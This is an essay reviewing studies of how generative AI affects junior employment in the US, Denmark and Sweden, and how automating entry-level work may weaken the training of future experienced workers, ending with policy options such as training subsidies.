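To test whether a bad year at the adopters explained the fall in junior jobs, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter, since a bad year should hurt both. Junior employment again fell by about 9% relative to senior employment, with the losses concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. When they lined firms up by the date of their first integrator ad, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after two years, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

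Adopters shrank their junior workforce by hiring less. They hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, and about one fewer junior left each quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% drop in hiring, but they divide by the average for all firms, which is about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are five times as large as other firms and hired roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so the cut is closer to 25% of their own hiring. That fits the fall in employment. An average adopter had about 226 juniors, and losing a net three a quarter for six quarters removes about 8% of them.

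The fall also varied with where juniors had studied. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model rate universities on a five-point scale, from globally elite institutions to those that accept almost anyone. The fall was largest for juniors from the middle group, solid national and regional universities, and smallest for those from the top and bottom groups. Exposure to AI rises steadily with a university's prestige, so it can't explain the whole pattern. One possibility is that firms still pay for the most able graduates and keep the cheapest, but Hosseini and Lichtinger don't test this.

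### How AI can help juniors and still cost them jobs

Experiments in customer support and writing found that AI helps beginners most, which seems to conflict with a fall in junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a way to reconcile the two. Economists call technological change "skill-biased" when it raises demand for educated workers relative to others. Hosseini and Lichtinger adapt this term to "seniority-biased" change, which compares ranks within the same firm.

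In this framework, AI reduces demand for juniors in two ways. It takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, and it makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same output. The experiments measured the second effect but not the first, because the experimenters decided who did which task. But if AI helps juniors more than it helps seniors, the firm can also give juniors some of the seniors' work, which works in the juniors' favour.

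Suppose a firm uses 100 hours of junior work a week. AI does 30 of those hours and makes juniors 20% more productive at the rest, which then takes 58 hours. If juniors also take on eight hours of seniors' work, they work 66 hours. To get back to 100, they would have to take on 42 hours of seniors' work.

The example assumes that the firm needs each kind of work in fixed amounts, as an audit needs both invoice checks and a final opinion. If the firm can instead use more of whichever kind of work becomes cheaper, higher productivity may increase demand for juniors. The framework also holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any jobs created by lower prices.

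Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for these shifts in 355,013 job ads from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior ads at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms, but not in senior ads. The junior result is only weakly significant. They found no sign that senior tasks had moved into junior ads, so that shift, which should help juniors, seems to have been weak.

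### Doubts about the American result

Adopters are larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and more of their juniors work in highly exposed occupations (47% compared with 22%). About half of adopters are in professional services or the information sector. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for trends in each sector, but the sectors are broad. The information sector includes software publishers, newspapers and film studios, so a slump in software alone could still affect the result.

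One test of whether rising interest rates could be responsible for adopters' cuts to junior jobs used earlier rate changes. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other firms after an unexpected rate rise. This is useful evidence against that explanation, although none of those rises was as large as the increase of 2022 and 2023.

Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, and this early start is harder to explain, as it was in other American data. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, since not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled by the second quarter of 2023, so managers were thinking about it. If they overestimated how much AI could soon do, some of the lost hiring could come back.

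The adopters' losses are also too small to account for a large national decline on their own. By the study's averages, these firms employed about one in eight of the sample's juniors, so a 9% fall at them would lower junior employment across the sample by just over 1%. AI's full effect could be larger, because many firms use it without advertising for a specialist and the main sample leaves out about 800 of the largest employers.

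### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured adoption by surveying about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. They counted a workplace as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 43% did.

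Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But the share of early-career workers changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point. Even if the share had fallen by that much at every workplace that encouraged chatbots, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). It fell by about 0.6 points, from around 8%, so adoption by these workplaces could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

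Changes in total hours, hiring and departures did not differ either. The same was true of employment and early-career jobs at workplaces that also bought their own chatbot and trained people to use it. Staff seem to have spent the time they saved on other tasks, as 85% of chatbot users said they did. Some users had new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework that a chatbot had written.

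The Danish adopters are easier to compare with other workplaces than the American ones are, because firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in employers' encouragement of chatbot use within an occupation. But many people in the comparison group used chatbots anyway. Where the employer did nothing to promote them, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one every day. Where the employer encouraged use but did nothing more, 18% used one every day. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use, which makes any effect harder to see.

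One Danish result supports the hopeful view of AI and beginners. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since 2022, especially into IT support and office work. There was no such link for teaching or accountancy, which require years of formal education. Chatbots may have helped these people do unfamiliar jobs, but people who have just changed jobs may also have more reason to use a chatbot.

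### Sweden and Finland

Sweden's records look more like the American ones. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used monthly data on every employee in the country up to June 2025. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to other jobs at the same employer. The fall was 4.9% at ages 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3%.

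Little changed in 2023, but the gap for the youngest group reached 2.9% in early 2024 and then almost doubled in a year. This gradual widening fits the spread of AI through workplaces better than the sudden American drop does.

The raw drop is much larger. The number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 44% from October 2022 to early 2025, compared with 11% in other jobs. The comparison within employers gives a smaller figure, probably because many of the employers it averages over had few or no young people in such jobs to begin with. It also removes the effect of whole firms shrinking.

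Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the average effect was about twice as large for young women as for young men. Women's concentration in jobs such as payroll administration explains about a third of the difference.

Lodefalk and colleagues had no data on which employers used AI. Employment was also already following different trends in exposed and other jobs before ChatGPT. For the youngest workers the earlier trend was slightly upward, so it can't explain the later fall, but the gain among the over-50s may just continue an earlier one. In a statement from Örebro University, Lodefalk said the youth decline "seems partly driven by the rise of generative AI". That reading is reasonable, but without adoption data it is an inference from timing and exposure.

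Swedish job ads give a different picture. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so Lodefalk and colleagues could separate the two events. In 4.6 million ads, demand for the most exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was about 6% and not statistically significant. With the exposure score used in most American studies, however, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release, so the result depends on the measure of exposure.

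Job ads that distinguish juniors from seniors also suggest that AI did not cause the weaker demand for juniors. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior ads fell considerably more than senior ones in exposed occupations, but the gap opened in 2021 and 2022 and its trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in remote work accounted for the apparent effect of ChatGPT in a simple before-and-after comparison.

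According to Lodefalk and colleagues, the economists Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no effect on young Finns, even when they compared jobs within the same employer. Studies of Finland and its neighbour thus reached opposite conclusions, although the two countries have similarly complete records.

### What happened in earlier recessions

If employment always falls most among young people in exposed jobs when hiring slows, such a fall is weak evidence that AI models caused it. Meng and Chen (2026) tested this in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, using American government records that go back before 2001. They sorted industries by today's AI exposure and measured employment changes in 21 states with complete data, around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and from 2022 to 2025.

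| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative fall for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

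The last row shows how much worse young workers did in exposed industries than elsewhere, after subtracting the same difference for older workers. This gap is nearly the same in all three periods, though no language model existed in the first two. So the age gap alone isn't enough to show that AI is the cause.

The recent period still differs from the two recessions. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both, but their employment has held up since 2022, and there has been no recession in that time. In periods without a recession between 2004 and 2019, the relative change for the young usually lay between about −8% and +9%. The recent fall was well outside that range, so something unusual has happened to young workers, and AI could be part of it. However, the fall was no longer statistically unusual when Meng and Chen compared industries only within the same broad sector.

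### What employers say

Employers' survey answers about junior jobs can conflict with firms' records. In an April 2024 survey that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, 78% of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But in Hosseini and Lichtinger's own data, juniors became less likely to leave firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. Either the managers did not carry out their plans or they confused dismissing graduates with not recruiting them.

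Company announcements can also be unreliable evidence of AI's effect on jobs. IBM's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for some roles because AI could replace roughly 7,800 jobs. Less than three years later, IBM announced a plan to triple entry-level hiring. Dropbox cited "the AI era of computing" when it cut 16% of its staff in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT came out. Blaming AI rather than falling sales lets a company present job cuts to investors as a sign of progress. Managers may also believe the explanation without having checked it. German managers were more likely to predict AI-related cuts when their firms' revenue was falling.

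Employers' answers also depend on whether the question is about the past or the future. A manager asked about the future may describe what AI could do, but has to think of actual jobs when asked about the past. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that many firms used generative AI but few saw much effect on employment.

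### Why the results differ

Job protection can't explain the difference between Denmark and the United States, because Danish firms can also hire and dismiss people at low cost. It may matter in Sweden, where the law tends to protect the longest-serving staff when a firm makes cuts. Young people would then bear most of any cuts, whatever caused them. Meng and Chen describe French evidence that also fits a market in which firms adjust mainly by changing how many people they hire. In exposed jobs, French employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts and also ended fewer of those contracts.

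Economic conditions explain much of the fall in job ads, but they explain the gap within Swedish employers less convincingly. Making the comparison within firms removes the effect of a weak economy on the whole firm. It doesn't remove the effect of firms stopping recruitment of junior office staff first when money is short, as the earlier American recessions suggest they do.

The Danish data end in December 2024, which may be too early to show an effect. They provide little evidence about the effects of the much better models that followed. In Sweden, nearly half of the fall came after the first half of 2024, and the gap in the American payroll records kept growing until mid-2026. But the end date can't explain why the Danish results differ from Hosseini and Lichtinger's, because their 9% gap had already appeared by mid-2024.

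The most likely reason the two studies conflict is that they define adoption differently. Telling staff to use a chatbot costs an employer almost nothing, and juniors still write the reports, only faster. A firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its systems may be planning to remove juniors from the process. Both results could therefore be right. The kind of tool may also matter. Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an assistant that works alongside a programmer, hired more entry-level software engineers.

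The less favourable explanation for the American result is that the firms posting integrator ads are technology-heavy and would have cut junior hiring after 2022 anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job ads capture the use of chatbots well, since people can use a chatbot without a specialist. Researchers could test the two explanations by surveying staff at firms that posted integrator ads and at similar firms that did not. If junior hiring fell only where AI had taken over whole tasks, the way firms use AI would explain the conflicting results. The ads would reflect something other than automation if hiring fell just as much at advertisers that had automated little.

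## Where experienced workers will come from

When an intern writes drafts, the employer can also watch a possible recruit at work before offering a permanent job, and some interns eventually become the experienced staff who win clients and check other people's work. The employer gets neither benefit when a language model writes the same drafts.

Suppose 35% of graduates hired after an interview prove unsuitable, compared with 15% of those hired after an internship, and each bad hire costs $50,000 (these figures are invented). A firm that hires ten graduates a year would then save an average of $100,000 a year by running internships, regardless of what work the interns produce. Work tests or longer probation might replace internships as a way to screen graduates, but the supply of future staff is harder to replace. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised this problem in comments to the business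 school IMD, asking "where do the organization's senior people come from?" if AI does juniors' routine work.

### Why firms may train too few people

A firm can hire experienced staff from other firms, but this fails if every firm tries it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, by Luis Garicano, applies the economist Gary Becker's old argument that firms are reluctant to pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker.

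Suppose training costs a law firm $80,000 and makes a lawyer's work worth $40,000 more a year to any law firm. Over 20 years the gain is $800,000, far more than the training cost. But a rival that paid nothing for the training can offer the lawyer a $35,000 raise and still profit. If the first firm matches the offer, it keeps only $5,000 a year and needs 16 years to recover its money.

Income from juniors' work used to limit this problem. According to Garicano, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, but it loses that income if a model does the review.

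A trainee could accept lower pay to make up the difference, but that wouldn't solve the problem described in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, how fast people learn depends on how many tasks firms across the economy leave to human workers, which no single firm or trainee can change.

The same economy can then settle into one of two states. In the first, firms automate little, workers learn quickly, skilled managers use AI to create new tasks for beginners, and cheaper AI makes people better off. In the second, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate a lot, workers learn little, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Profits are about the same in both states, so firms have little reason to leave the trap. The trap exists only where people can learn a lot on the job, and the model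 doesn't show which state a real economy is in.

### Learning beside experts

Automating junior work can slow growth even if every beginner still finds a job. Enrique Ide reaches this result in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, using a model where people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert runs a project, gives some of its routine tasks to machines and hires novices for the rest. Each novice works beside one expert and learns that expert's skill.

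Each expert who runs a project hires more than one novice, so there are only enough novices for the more skilled experts, and the least skilled run no projects. The best methods therefore spread with each generation. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

(N − I)^θ,

where N is the number of tasks in a project, I is the number that machines do, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. N − I is also the number of novices each expert hires.

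With the settings Ide uses for graphs, an expert hires 1.7 novices and output grows by 30% per period. If machines take over more tasks and the expert hires only 1.2, output immediately rises by 68%, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because the displaced novices go to experts who previously had no project. But those experts are less skilled, so the novices learn less and later pass on less, and growth falls to 10% per period. After three periods output is slightly lower than without the extra automation, and after four it is 16% lower.

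Whether this automation leaves people worse off overall depends on how much they value the future. If a period is ten years and the machines cost nothing, it reduces total welfare when people discount the future by less than about 4.9% a year. Ide's graphs use a discount rate of about 4%.

Novices can't prevent the loss by paying top experts to keep junior places open, because wages can't fall below zero and a bank can't repossess tacit knowledge if a novice defaults on a loan. Top experts therefore ignore part of what a place is worth to a novice and automate too much. Ide suggests that this helps explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, though firms also reject people they consider unsuitable.

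The result can reverse if automation saves experts so much time that they run many more projects and hire more novices in total. This is less likely if the experts have to check everything the machines produce. Automating tasks that teach nothing doesn't harm learning, and technology that creates valuable new tasks for novices raises both output and growth.

No data yet show whether juniors displaced by AI end up with weaker mentors. Ide relies on evidence from other settings, such as a study of economists who finished their training when academic jobs were scarce. Those economists started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research productivity was lower for years.

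The September 2025 version of the paper also estimated the possible loss of growth. If g is annual growth per person, a the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, x the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and T the years in each half of a career, annual growth falls by

100(1 + g)[1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)] percentage points.

Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years. With these values, automating 5% of entry-level tasks reduces growth by 0.05 points a year, and automating 30% reduces it by 0.35 points. In the 30% case, a one-time productivity gain of 7% disappears within 20 years, and output in 2100 is 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

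Ide describes these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that AI only automates junior tasks and does not speed up innovation. They also depend heavily on the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If that share were only a third, the larger loss would shrink from 0.35 to 0.09 points.

### When simple work no longer pays for training

In Ide's model, novices learn everything from an expert in one period, but a real firm can teach slowly so that trainees have a reason to stay. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) studies how AI affects this bargain. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make fully trained workers more productive, which gives firms more to gain from training them.

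Whether training junior workers remains worthwhile depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) simplifies this to the value of an expert with AI divided by the value of AI alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

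A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose trainees work unpaid and can leave at any time with what they have learned. They stay only if the rest of the training is worth the wait, so the firm has to hold some knowledge back until the end. If both sides discount the future at a rate r, a trainee with T years left can know only enough to produce a fraction e^(−rT) of a trained person's output. The firm's total gain in today's money is then

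T × e^(−rT) × a trained person's yearly output.

The gain is largest when T = 1/r, with the trainee starting at 1/e, or about 37%, of a trained person's output. AI that produces less than this doesn't change the plan, because the trainee is more useful from the first day. If AI produces more, the firm has to teach more at the start and has less left to teach in exchange for work. The table shows three invented cases with r at 20%.

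| | Trained person's yearly output | AI's yearly output alone | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | None | 5 years | $184,000 |
| AI does the simple work | $100,000 | $80,000 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| AI also helps the trained person | $220,000 | $80,000 | 5 years | $405,000 |

If it costs $100,000 to recruit and set up a trainee, the firm stops training in the second case but not in the third. A law firm could be in either position. Better contract-review software reduces what a new associate can offer, while software that lets an experienced associate handle twice as many clients increases what the firm gains from training new ones.

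The ratio is hard to use. A firm would have to measure how much of an expert's output goes beyond what AI could do alone, and AI may improve greatly during a worker's five years of training.

### What South Korean engineers and students describe

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Sumin Yu and Taesup Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each in March 2026. Six were software engineers with at least six years' experience. The other eight, whom Yu and Moon call juniors, were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. Yu and Moon grouped the interviewees' answers into themes and looked for accounts that didn't fit.

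The experienced engineers said they now used AI for simple coding, early debugging and documentation that they would once have given to juniors. The founder of a start-up dismissed many junior engineers in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect. He had begun his own career with the same kind of simple work. An engineer at a large company disagreed and said that juniors there did much the same work, and learned much the same things, as before. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect juniors at large companies, but this one case is their only evidence.

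The students described learning less at university. One earned the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he couldn't rely on ChatGPT. He had tried to do without it on other assignments, but gave up because classmates who used it were getting almost perfect scores. Another student said she had only seen good examples and didn't know what to avoid. An experienced engineer said, in almost the same words, that knowing what to avoid makes someone senior. That knowledge matters more when a model writes the code and a person has to find the mistakes.

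Yu and Moon interviewed people about how they think they learn. They recruited participants through personal and professional contacts and did not test their skills, so the interviews can suggest how AI might interfere with training but not how often it does.

Experiments provide some evidence that people learn less when they use AI. Afrouzi and colleagues cite one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which people randomly assigned to use AI gained fewer skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for help.

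### Whether models can teach beginners

A model can also help people learn, especially if it makes them do a task and then criticises their work. Louie and Yang (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors practise with patients simulated by a language model. Those randomly chosen to receive AI feedback as well got better at asking questions and reflecting back what patients said. The others did not improve, and their empathy declined. Similarly, a junior who drafts letters that nobody corrects may keep making the same mistakes.

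Models can also teach academic subjects. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Students took tests written by former GRE question writers before and after, and learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found gains. Some of the instructors' tools withheld answers, including a programming assistant that explained errors but didn't write any graded code.

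Not all of these tools work well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a two-year randomised trial in which an AI tutor that coached students instead of giving answers produced small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software. Many studies test students right after a lesson, so they can't show what students remember later.

The counsellor experiment is the closest of these to workplace training, because listening to a distressed person relies largely on tacit knowledge. An accounting firm could have a model play a warehouse manager who gives evasive answers about missing stock. A trainee could practise 20 such conversations in a week instead of waiting months for a real one. But the simulation can include only situations that its designers or the model can produce, and a trainee also has to learn how people behave at the firm and with its clients.

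Nobody yet knows whether such practice produces experienced workers, because the necessary data hardly exist. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the large records of how people use AI don't measure what those people learned, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

### Who could pay for training

Firms could train juniors by keeping some difficult work for them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm that assigns juniors a share of the tasks AI can't do, has them work without AI help, and accepts lower quality. If a senior's client review is worth $1,000 and a junior's is worth $700, giving juniors 50 reviews a year costs the firm $15,000. One of the Korean engineers described a cheaper method. Newcomers to her team first find a mistake as small as a missing full stop and take the correction through every step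 of a software release. Later they have to find a problem and solve it.

Firms could also change what beginners practise on. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career in which people move from answering calls to handling difficult cases, then to judging quality and designing AI conversations. The paper leaves open whether firms would pay for this. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the cost through an industry training scheme. This would reduce the fear of poaching, but firms outside the scheme could still hire its graduates.

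Regulators sometimes require workers to practice their skills. Yu and Moon note that American nuclear operators must train regularly in simulators, because they rarely use their emergency skills in automated plants. A similar rule could require trainee auditors to complete some audits unaided. Such a rule would be harder to justify for marketing assistants, because their mistakes don't endanger anyone.

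Most trainees couldn't afford to take much lower wages during training, but they could agree to work for less afterwards, an option Rayo mentions. This lets people without savings pay for their training later and gives the firm time to recover its costs. But the agreement ties the worker to one employer, and a court may not enforce it.

The state can subsidize training without tying trainees to a firm. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. A much smaller refund might be enough. For the trainee described earlier, who costs $60,000 a year and whose work falls in value from $50,000 to $20,000 because of AI, a 50% refund would return the firm's net cost to the original $10,000.

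A subsidy for trainees risks paying for people whom firms would have hired anyway. Suppose firms would hire 100 trainees without a subsidy and 120 with one, and the state pays $30,000 a year for each trainee for two years. The total is $7.2 million, or $360,000 for each of the 20 additional trainees. Paying only for hires above a firm's usual number would cost less, but would give nothing to firms that already train many people.

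A general tax on AI could backfire. Afrouzi and colleagues find that it would discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks as well as to automate. Their preferred policy taxes profits from automation and subsidises spending on new tasks at the same rate. Tax officials would have to tell the two uses apart, which is difficult when one subscription serves both. Universities could reduce the training firms need to provide. Rayo proposes that they teach broad principles, but this would help only if graduates could then do more than AI alone.

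### Signs of a coming shortage

A fall in junior hiring doesn't necessarily lead to a shortage of experienced staff. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI raises productivity, a firm may freeze junior hiring for a while and then return to its old mix of juniors and seniors. If AI instead helps people learn faster, the firm may permanently need fewer juniors.

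Suppose a profession has 100 experienced workers and four retire each year. If training takes five years, the profession needs 20 juniors in training at any time to replace them. If AI shortens training to three years, 12 are enough. But if training still takes five years, 12 juniors supply only 2.4 experienced workers a year, and the number of experienced workers falls by 1.6 a year. To judge whether a profession has enough juniors, we therefore need to know how long they take to become competent without help.

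*The Capability Transfer* proposes a "pipeline index" that multiplies how much juniors practise unaided by the share of tasks AI still can't do. If juniors do half as much unaided practice and AI takes over 40% of the tasks that once needed people, the index falls to 0.3 of its original level (0.5 × 0.6). The index treats practice on tasks AI can do as useless for becoming senior. The Korean engineers' careers suggest otherwise, since they learned from simple work that AI can now do.

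A shortage should appear first among people with about five years' experience, because the graduates firms didn't hire in 2023 would have reached that level in 2028. Employers would then take longer to fill these posts, poach from each other more often and raise pay for them faster than for other staff. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) identifies a later sign, which is that checking work costs more as fewer people can do it. By then, it would take years to train replacements.

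Pay would also help distinguish a shortage of experienced workers from a fall in demand for them. If models replace experienced workers too, the number employed could shrink without any rise in pay, because employers would no longer be competing for them.
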